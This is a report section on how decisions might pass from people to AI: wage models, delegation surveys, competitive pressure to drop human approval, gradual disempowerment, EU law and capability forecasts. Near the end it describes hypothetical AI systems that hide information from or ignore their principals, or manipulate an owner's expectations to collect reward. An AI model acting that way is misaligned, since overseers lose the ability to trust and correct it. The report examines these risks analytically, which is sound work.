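Restrepo also shows that total wages can't end up lower than in an economy without AI. Suppose the average worker produced $40,000 a year before AGI. Ten such workers could move to a zone without AI and produce $400,000 a year, as before. If they had been earning only $30,000 each in the AI economy, their leaving would cut its output by only $300,000, so total output would rise. An economy that already makes the best use of its people and machines can't gain from such a move, so wages must average at least $40,000.

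This protects the average worker but not every trade. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for every kind of work, A would double as C halved, and wages would stay the same. If they halved it only for checking food labels, A would hardly change and food technologists would lose nearly half their pay. Pay also drops when machines become able to do the last task in a trade, because its workers lose the premium they earned as the only people who could do that task. Restrepo expects gradual changes if a shortage of compute is holding automation back, and sudden ones if a lack of better algorithms is.

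The argument also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would have to compete with data centres for land and electricity. Restrepo replies that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, but a worker who owns no land could still be worse off.

In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the benefit to workers much less certain. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's economy already has a good deal of automation, and moving from here to full automation might leave workers worse off. They cite research showing that wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

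### Human tasks that keep their value

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) starts from the observation that movement and perception are much harder for computers than abstract reasoning. If growth depends on physical tasks that would take too much compute, or that machines could not do with any amount of compute, labour's share of income settles at a positive level instead of shrinking to zero.

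Suppose the people in the 100-worker economy always spend a tenth of their income on something that only people can make. With 45,000 units of compute, nothing changes, because labour's share is already 10%. With 495,000 units, compute earns $495 million, which is now nine-tenths of all income, so the workers share $55 million. Each earns $550,000 instead of $50,000. (That buys eleven times as many machine-made goods, but no more of other people's time.)

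This result holds only if the task remains impossible to automate. If automating it just takes a very large amount of compute, the growing supply of compute will eventually be enough, and better robots could make that happen sooner.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a chain of tasks in which the weak links hold back the rest. They estimate that, task by task, the productivity of machines and other capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. At that rate, machines' relative productivity roughly doubles every 25 years, but the slower human tasks limit the gain in overall production. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Large gains come only after machines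 take over the vast majority of the weak links.

On this account, choosing a hypothesis could become very well paid, because the rest of the work could not proceed until it was done. But the agents in Anthropic's research project already chose their own hypotheses, so the scarce task may instead be choosing the problem.

Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026) describes a thought experiment in which capital's share, rather than labour's, falls to zero. This could happen if machines always need people to be useful, because a glut of machines would then make people the scarce input. It could also happen if compute becomes so abundant that it is free, in which case a wage equal to the cost of compute would also be zero. The post offers this as a reductio, not a forecast, but it is a reminder that Restrepo's result depends on compute staying valuable however abundant it becomes.

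### Work that people want from a person

Some customers may pay for a human waiter or therapist even when a machine is just as good. Restrepo doubts this would be true of most work. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". In his model, a preference for people only raises the amount of compute needed to offset it.

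Thompson and colleagues give sport as an example of work people would keep. Spectators care about human struggle and achievement, so it's hard to see what amount of compute could replace an athlete. That seems right, but a society can employ only so many athletes. For work that machines could do, Restrepo's model implies a ceiling on pay. If replicating a waiter takes $50,000 of compute a year, restaurants will switch to machines before they pay a waiter more than that. Human waiters would earn less than the ceiling, since the job would stay human only while plenty of people were willing to do it for low pay.

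People's tastes can also change. *Who lets AI take over* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 30,994 people in 35 countries about giving AI the role of companion, mental health adviser, doctor or children's teacher. People were most willing to let AI be a companion, a role one might have expected them to keep for other people.

### Owning the machines and living on the proceeds

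Owners of compute earn an income from it because it is scarce and productive, without having to decide anything. They would lose that income if compute became too abundant to be worth paying for, or if governments or whoever actually controlled the machines stopped respecting their claim. Thompson and colleagues worry instead that shareholders of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power. Restrepo assumes that workers receive the value of what they add to output, but if shareholders had that much power, workers might not receive even that.

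People who own no compute could still receive part of its earnings. Restrepo mentions a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource like land and sharing the returns. In the 100-worker economy with 495,000 units, a 10% tax on compute income would give each person $495,000, nearly ten times the wage. But this income would depend on law and politics, because the recipients supply nothing scarce that production requires. It would end if those who control the machines no longer had to listen to everyone else.

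Money would not replace everything people get from work. Restrepo observes that if half of all workers stopped today, the economy would collapse, while in his AGI economy nobody would miss them. Thompson and colleagues add that people whose basic needs are met may want to work for learning or creative expression. Automating everything would then deprive them of something they value, unless AI could provide a substitute.

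### Stating what is wanted and answering for the result

The grocery chain's owner could let an AI system choose between prepared meals and haulage while still telling it that she wants a steady income and secure jobs for her oldest employees. She has this role because she knows things about her own wants that nobody else does. The role would end if the AI could predict her answers so well that it stopped asking, and it would mean much less if most of her wants came from the AI's suggestions.

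Nobody earns a wage for it, either. Thompson and colleagues point out that Restrepo's formula for output already includes what consumers value. In such an economy, people's wants guide all the machines, but mostly through spending, so someone without an income has little influence.

To bear liability, a director needs something to lose, such as her savings, her right to run a company or her freedom. Suppose that whoever signs for the chain's food safety faces a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $1 million claim. A person with $5,000 in the bank could not credibly take on that risk, so the financial part of the job suits the rich. But the expected cost is only $1,000 a year, and an insurer with many clients could take on the risk for not much more. Insurance could therefore end the financial role, and a law that let companies exist without human members or directors could end much of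 the rest. The risk of prison is harder to insure against, but being employed to bear it is not an attractive job.

### Keeping the right to decide without the control

An owner can lose real authority even if nobody deceives her. Suppose that five of every 100 proposals from the chain's AI are bad. The owner has no figures of her own and relies on instinct, rejecting 60% of the bad proposals and 10% of the good ones. On average she rejects three bad proposals and 9.5 good ones, so about three-quarters of her rejections are mistakes. If a good proposal gains $10,000 and a bad one loses $10,000, the chain earns $835,000 when she uses her judgment and $900,000 when she approves everything.

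She should therefore approve every proposal unless a bad one loses more than about 3.2 times what a good one gains. She keeps her formal authority and may use it for the rare proposal that could ruin the company. But as the AI improves, she has less reason to use that authority on ordinary proposals, and she gradually loses the practice that made her instinct useful.

The AI also influences what the owner gets to judge. Park describes systems that sort incoming cases, generate the options and summarize long documents. She can still switch the AI off if profits fall, but if the managers who used to run the stores have left, doing so might close the chain for weeks, which would cost her more than most of the AI's mistakes.

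Shareholders and ministers have long faced a similar problem. Few shareholders could assess a company's investment plan, and ministers sign far more than they can read. They still keep some control. Shareholders can read audited accounts, compare the company with its rivals, sell their shares or vote out the directors. Ministers can consult another department, and they hear from the opposition and the press when officials get things wrong.

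Some of these methods would work for the grocery owner. She can compare her profits with those of other chains, or ask a second AI for its opinion. She can also give her AI the same decision a hundred times, changing the details to see what alters the answer, which no civil servant would tolerate. Park tested AI models in roughly this way.

The comparison with human experts fails partly because they have careers, and an employer can change their pay, watch them more closely or replace them. But the developer of a commercial AI system sets the limits of its behaviour in training, and a customer can adjust the instructions but not those limits. Park calls this "stacked delegation", because the customer delegates to a system that somebody else controls. Rival AI advisers are also less useful if they are copies of one model, since a minister's human advisers check each other largely because they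 disagree and want to win.

A deeper difference is who gains the lost authority. When shareholders lose control of a company, its managers gain it, and when a minister loses control of a department, its officials do, so people still make the decisions. When the grocery owner can no longer judge her AI's proposals, some control may pass to the developer, but nobody there is thinking about prepared meals, and no person has replaced her in most of the chain's decisions.

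### What people say they want to keep

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each person considered nine tasks, each from a different area of life, such as travel, work or health, and said how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. They wanted the AI to do everything in 15.0% of cases, nothing in 16.0%, and part of the task in the remaining 69.0%.

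The answers varied by area. People wanted complete automation in 25.3% of communication tasks but only 10.0% of mental health tasks, where 31.8% of answers rejected AI altogether. On average, they trusted a human worker about as much as a human working with an AI, and trusted an AI alone somewhat less. People who trusted the AI more for a task, or had already used AI for it, wanted to delegate more of it. Those who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted to delegate less, though this effect was much weaker than that of trust.

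Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person stays involved. One participant wanted the AI to act autonomously but submit major changes for approval. However, only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly included a right to review, approve or override. That figure probably understates the wish for control, because the question was about how the AI should do the task and did not mention oversight. It still suggests that most people do not think of approval first.

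The participants were also unusually comfortable with AI, and the tasks were everyday ones such as booking travel or finding recipes. Wheeler and colleagues cite an audit of 844 tasks in paid work, in which workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI. On nearly half the tasks, workers wanted more human control than experts thought necessary. People in neither study were asked whether they would let a machine choose their goals.

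### Paying for the right to choose

In experiments, unlike surveys, keeping a decision can cost participants money. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, asked participants when they would let someone else choose a project, then had them value the possible payoffs separately, as plain gambles. Most participants delegated only when doing so offered them a clearly better gamble, so they valued the right to decide for its own sake. Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, likewise found that people paid to control their own payoffs and delegated less than they should have.

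Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, used a simpler method with 1,422 people online. For each participant, they found two lotteries she considered equally good, then measured how much she would pay to pick one herself instead of letting another person pick for her. Most participants (53.8%) would pay to choose, 19.1% would pay nothing either way, and 27.1% would pay to avoid choosing. On average, people gave up 5% of the value at stake to make the choice themselves.

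When a coin toss replaced the other person, the average payment fell by half, so people seem to care partly about not having somebody else decide for them. A coin has no judgment, which makes it a poor stand-in for an AI, but *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports a similar pattern in experiments on hiring and forecasting. Participants delegated too little to both an AI and a human, even after learning that both performed better than they did, but they delegated more readily to the AI. The wish to decide for oneself may therefore do less to stop people from handing decisions to machines than to other people.

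*Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) describes three experiments with 841 people, in which how people weighed keeping control against getting a better result depended on the context. If the grocery owner valued deciding at 5% of what a decision earned, she would keep making a decision that earned $1 million until the AI could earn more than $1,050,000 from it. That would slow delegation a little. An owner who disliked choosing would delegate even to a slightly worse machine.

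The experiments don't show whether people would notice losing real authority. Freundt and colleagues' participants paid to choose between lotteries they liked equally, so they gained nothing from choosing except the act itself. An owner who enjoys pressing "approve" might keep enjoying it long after her approval stopped affecting what the company does.

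## Whether and when the remaining decisions could pass to machines

People may be willing to pay to keep making a decision themselves, but an owner in a competitive market can do so only if the cost doesn't ruin her. If AI comes to decide better and faster than people, companies that wait for a human could lose to companies that don't, and the same could happen to armies and governments. Slow adoption and the law both hold back the shift to AI, and people may resist it. AI could therefore be able to make every decision long before people let it, and most forecasts cover only what AI will be able to do.

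### The argument from competition

The main reason to build an AI system that acts without supervision is competitive advantage, according to *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates* (Tallinn and Ngo, 2022). Once an AI makes better strategic decisions than people, consulting a person only slows it down. High-frequency trading already works this way, though trading programs choose from a narrow range of actions.

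Suppose a wholesaler offers surplus chicken to two grocery chains, and the first to accept gets it. There are 200 lots a year, and a good one saves the buyer $2,000. The first chain's AI accepts within a second, while the second chain's AI needs a manager's approval, which takes twenty minutes, so the first chain gets every lot. If the second chain drops the approval step, it wins half of them. If 2% of those lots are spoiled and the chain loses $10,000 on each, it saves $196,000 on the 98 good lots and loses $20,000 on the two spoiled ones. The second chain therefore gains $176,000 a year by dropping the approval step, and should keep it only if a spoiled lot costs more than $98,000.

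Higher-level decisions are less urgent. The owner can spend a month thinking about haulage, because the business would take years to build. The pressure on her comes from the quality of the AI's choices. If a chain grew by 5% a year under an AI's strategy and by 3% under its owner's, it would be 47% larger after 20 years with the AI. An owner who kept her own strategy would fall seriously behind, but slowly, and she could accept that if she had no impatient shareholders. Competition should therefore force people out of fast, frequent decisions long before it forces them out of choosing goals.

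In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend the argument from companies to whole societies. They expect companies with strict human oversight to fall behind, perhaps until they can't compete at all. Employers also face fewer taxes and rules for AI systems than for human staff. People who expect AI to take over a skill have less reason to learn it, which makes AI more likely to take it over. None of this requires a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a plot by machines.

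"Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper, argues mainly that economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to educate them and listen to them. If most of its revenue came from AI companies, that reason would weaken even if elections continued. Those companies could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making it harder for people to use politics to recover their economic losses.

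People might still live well after a full handover. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a future in which people keep their wealth, or even gain more, but direct a shrinking share of the economy. Taken far enough, this would already be full handover. In "absolute disempowerment", AI outbids people for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs.

The paper describes mechanisms without measuring their strength, but at least one leading AI company describes its own position in similar terms. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it expected to slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It believed that a pause by one laboratory would mainly change which laboratory was ahead.

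### When people stopped helping chess computers

In chess, unlike business, people can measure fairly well whether a human improves a machine's decisions. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2005, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won a "freestyle" tournament, which allowed any combination of people and computers. They finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov (2010) concluded in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that a good method of working with the machine had mattered more than the player's strength.

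The human contribution seems to have lasted at least a few more years. Kevin Kelly reported in *Wired* in 2014 that human-machine teams won 53 games at a freestyle event that year, while computers playing alone won 42. These totals are weak evidence because they depend on how many games each side played. Chess programs have since become much stronger. In correspondence chess, where players have days per move and may use computers, nearly all top-level games now end in draws. Humans probably stopped adding measurable strength between the mid-2010s and the early 2020s, roughly two decades after Deep Blue's victory. A more exact date isn't possible, partly because perfect play probably leads to a draw, which hides small differences in skill.

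A machine that beats the best human may still benefit from human help for years, but that help can eventually become worthless. An owner who still improves her AI's proposals can't assume she always will.

But chess may be a poor guide to harder decisions. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat it as an exception because a chess computer gains so much from calculation. They argue that trained teams with simple tools can already extract nearly all the useful information from data on an election, for example. They therefore predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than such teams at forecasting geopolitical events. Choosing a line of business is more like forecasting an election than choosing a chess move, so if their prediction fails, the case for keeping people in high-level decisions will be much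 weaker.

Chess computers also never chose a goal. The rules fixed it as checkmate, and the machines took over planning and execution.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case against a rapid handover in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades, and describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of".

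In their account, AI affects society when people use it, and improvements in the laboratory are only the first step. Developers then have to turn a new ability into a product, early users have to learn to work with it, and organisations have to rebuild themselves around it. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, calls this last stage the slowest and says it has hardly begun, even in software. When electricity arrived, factory owners at first only replaced their steam engines with electric power, which did not work well. The large gains came from rearranging factories around the assembly line, which took about 40 years and required new ways of training and hiring workers and new labour laws.

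Unreliability also slows the adoption of AI. Suppose an agent succeeds at 70% of a company's tasks. The company can hand those tasks over if they are the same ones every time, but if the agent fails unpredictably, someone has to check all its work. Common tests of AI agents give the same score in either case. Narayanan's team found that across models three leading companies had released over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

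This is a good reply to the argument from competition. In the chicken example, the chain gains by dropping the manager's check because only 2% of lots are spoiled. If the AI also misread one offer in five and lost $10,000 each time, buying without the check would lose money. Companies that delegate too early therefore also lose ground to competitors.

Narayanan expects most knowledge workers to become like crane operators, who control a machine that does the heavy lifting. In software, writing code was perhaps only a third of the work. Somebody still has to decide what to build and understand the result well enough to take responsibility for it, and these parts of the work may be growing. Similarly, when engines replaced oars, ships began to need specialists in navigation and steering. Narayanan's expectation is close to the amplifier view, with people moving up to higher-level decisions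 as machines take over the lower-level ones.

### Replies from each side

The journalist Derek Thompson admires the essay but asks what would happen if AI learned to improve itself. Each system could then build a better one, and AI's abilities might grow much faster than those of any earlier technology. Narayanan replies that self-improvement in a laboratory would not remove the obstacles outside it. A new medical treatment, for example, often needs a trial that involves thousands of people and takes 10 to 15 years. Anthropic takes self-improvement very seriously but partly agrees with Narayanan. It points out that more intelligence can't show what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward.

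These obstacles limit how quickly decisions produce results, but they don't ensure that people make the decisions. An AI system could choose the disease, design the trial and decide what to do with the results, even if the trial still took ten years. So slow economic growth would not prove that people were still making the decisions.

The slow adaptation of existing companies may also matter less if new ones are built around AI from the start, since a new chain, for example, would have no pricing department to reorganise. Kulveit and colleagues expect decision-makers who resist handover to be replaced by those who don't, so handover could happen even if the old companies never change. But most of the AI-run businesses that researchers have tried so far lost money, which gives existing companies more time to adapt.

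*AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay, points out that gradual effects at first do not show that AI will stay similar to earlier technologies. Its near-term forecast is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than its title suggests, and it calls them "closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. Another critic, in *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, reads them as expecting, within a few decades, systems that could replace people in much of what they do, and thinks "normal" is the wrong word for that.

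Narayanan and Kapoor call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. Narayanan thinks a future in which AI owns and runs companies would be dystopian even if the AI had good aims, and he wants laws and politics to prevent it. His disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is smaller than one might expect, since both sides think people could lose control by deploying AI badly. Narayanan is cautiously optimistic that this won't happen, while Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

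Kapoor and Narayanan take the optimistic position in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They warn against restricting AI companies over harms that haven't happened yet, and prefer to make society more resilient to misuse. That is reasonable for harms that people can see and repair, but a gradual loss of people's real authority over decisions might be hard to see until they no longer had the skills to reverse it.

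### Whether people would resist

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks both the optimists' critics and many forecasters leave out politics. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that the feedback in *Gradual Disempowerment* always makes the problem worse. In that scenario, AI companies use their wealth to gain political influence, which brings them more wealth, but the losers never mount an effective opposition. He finds this implausible and borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

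People also respond to what they expect. In a bank run, customers who believe a sound bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of extremely powerful AI. Such a break could come before the AI does, and could slow the AI's development, reverse it or send countries in different directions.

Kulveit and colleagues considered the objection that people would notice the process and stop it. They replied that people might notice and still fail to coordinate, because pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. Much then depends on when people resist. A strike works while the employer needs workers, and a refusal to pay taxes works while the government needs the money. If people wait until machines do most of the work, neither may be effective any longer.

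Expectations could also speed up a handover by discouraging people from learning skills or by encouraging competition to build AI. Tallinn and Ngo cite research suggesting that talk of an AI race helps to cause one. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect surprises, but doesn't estimate how likely people are to resist a handover or how long they could do so.

### What European law requires

A law can solve the problem of the chicken lots by requiring every chain to have a person approve each purchase, so that none loses by waiting for approval. The European Union has two such rules, though not for buying chicken, and both cover decisions that affect people.

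Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan would usually count. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

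The word "solely" could have made this rule very easy to evade, since a company would only need someone to sign at the end. European data protection authorities therefore say in their guidance that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In this report's terms, the court found that the score could hold real authority even though the lender had formal authority.

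In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may make such decisions automatically. Its draft also stated that a fully automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That wording would give companies a clearer right to make routine decisions without human involvement.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to choose job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override or ignore the output, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

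These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

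Both articles are meant to secure real authority, but they can guarantee only some of what it requires. A law can give a recruiter a stop button and an explanation of the AI's ranking, but it is much harder to ensure that she has time to read the applications.

They also cover almost the opposite of what someone worried about full handover might want. They protect a person whom the chain's AI rejects for a job, but they do not generally stop the same AI from closing 20 stores or turning the company into a haulage business. Employment law might give the workers some say in those decisions. A company could obey both articles even if its owner had no real authority over its goals.

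### Forecasts of what AI could do

Surveys of AI researchers are an obvious place to look for the gap between what AI can do and what people let it do. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2018) reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. When the question was about occupations instead of tasks, the date was more than 70 years later. In the 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the two dates were 2047 and 2116.

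Researchers were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions, so the 69 years between those dates are not an estimate of how long society would take to adopt the technology. Since an occupation consists of tasks, a machine that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The gap therefore mostly shows how much the answers depend on the wording. The surveys did not measure when people would let machines decide, and their forecasts of capability are now mainly of historical interest.

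The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published forecasts with much shorter timelines in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. That same month, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg estimated a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg (*Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). Legg uses the term for an AI system that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do.

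| Forecast | What would have to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people | Even odds by 2061 |
| 2023 survey | The same | Even odds by 2047 |
| AI Futures Project | AI could replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI could beat top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Shane Legg | Minimal AGI | Provisionally 65% before 2028 |

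Legg's 65% and the AI Futures Project's range estimate different things, because minimal AGI is a much lower bar than beating top experts. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development substantially, and whether to slow it is a human decision. None of these forecasts gives a date for full handover. Even if an AI were better than every expert at choosing a line of business, the law could still require a person to make the choice, or the owner could insist on making it.

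Forecasts differ even on the first step, which is AI doing many work tasks reliably. An overview by the Carnegie Endowment places Narayanan and Kapoor in a "patient" group that expects this to take more than ten years. It puts OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei among the "alarmed", who expect it within five to ten years. Some of the difference comes from what counts as "reliably", since a system can do very well in tests years before a company trusts it to work unsupervised.

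Anthropic's three scenarios, published in June 2026, have no dates or probabilities. They describe how far AI might take over its own development:

- Progress stalls, but today's AI spreads through the economy. Anthropic thinks this unlikely.
- AI does most of the work of developing AI, while people choose the research directions and judge the results. Anthropic thinks the evidence points this way.
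- AI systems design and build their own successors, and people mainly oversee and check them.

In the middle scenario, people keep the high-level decisions, at least formally. Anthropic suggests that a company of 100 people could then do the work of as many as 100,000, so each person would direct as much work as 1,000 people do now. If the work of each of those 1,000 required one planning decision a week, a person working 40 hours a week would have 2.4 minutes for each decision and no time for anything else. They might choose the overall direction with care, but they would have to leave most of the planning to AI.

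### From capability to handover

Even if AI could make every decision in 2028, people would hand over different decisions at very different times. Anthropic released Claude Code as a preview in February 2025 and made automatic approval the default for most individual and team subscribers 18 months later. Factories took about 40 years to reorganise around electricity. A country might never let a machine decide whether to go to war, although it could come to rely on one to determine whether an attack had begun.

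The gap should be short where decisions are frequent, mistakes do little harm and results come quickly, and longer where the law requires a person to decide or results take years. Competition shortens the gap only when rivals are free to delegate, so a rule that binds them all can keep it from shrinking. Such a rule works better within one country than between countries. Anthropic points out that training an AI system is far easier to hide than building a missile silo, and that a laboratory that secretly kept working during a pause could take the lead.

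As AI improves, decisions can pass to machines without anybody announcing it. A government might keep its rule that a minister must approve every large contract, while the ministry loses the staff who could have assessed the contracts without AI. People would then be letting machines decide before any law transferred the decisions to them.

### Can goals pass to machines that serve human wishes?

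Suppose the grocery chain's owner asks its AI for a steady income and secure jobs for her oldest employees, and the AI provides both by turning the company into a haulage business. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They observe that lower goals serve higher ones, and that people can lose control of the lower goals while keeping control of the higher ones. By this definition the owner is still in control, because haulage is only a means to what she wanted. Machines could make every other decision in the company while she still chose its highest goals.

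The highest-level decision is still hers only if the AI changes course when she changes her mind. Suppose that at 60 she decides she would rather provide cheap food in poor neighbourhoods. If the company has already sold its kitchens and signed 20-year haulage contracts, the AI may go on pursuing a goal that nobody has any more. Chin and colleagues count the inability to reset goals as a loss of control. A charitable trust can have a similar problem when it follows the instructions of a founder who died a century ago, but a court can sometimes change those instructions.

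It also matters which wishes the AI serves. Tallinn and Ngo distinguish between what a person intends and what she would want if fully informed. An AI that pursues her fully informed wishes might conclude that it understands them better than she does, and then hide information from her or ignore her orders. It would still be acting on her wishes in a sense, but its estimate of them would have replaced her decision. Tallinn and Ngo therefore want AI systems to do only what people have delegated to them, and never to take an action they have explicitly forbidden.

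An obedient AI could still influence the orders it receives. If it earns a reward whenever a business owner is satisfied, it can earn that reward by improving the business or by lowering her expectations. Six months of reports about a difficult market might persuade her that a 3% profit is excellent, and she would then set that goal herself for the AI to meet. People have always got some of their goals from parents, friends and advertisers, so influence alone does not mean that a machine has taken over the choice of goal. The danger is greater here because the system that influences the goal must also achieve it.

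Another problem is that people in a society want different things. Some would use a country's new wealth to cut taxes, others to build hospitals. An AI system that tried to serve everyone would have to decide how much weight to give each wish, which is a high-level decision even if the system has no wishes of its own. People can keep that decision only if they continue to settle such disagreements themselves, through elections, courts and bargaining, and the machines act on the result.
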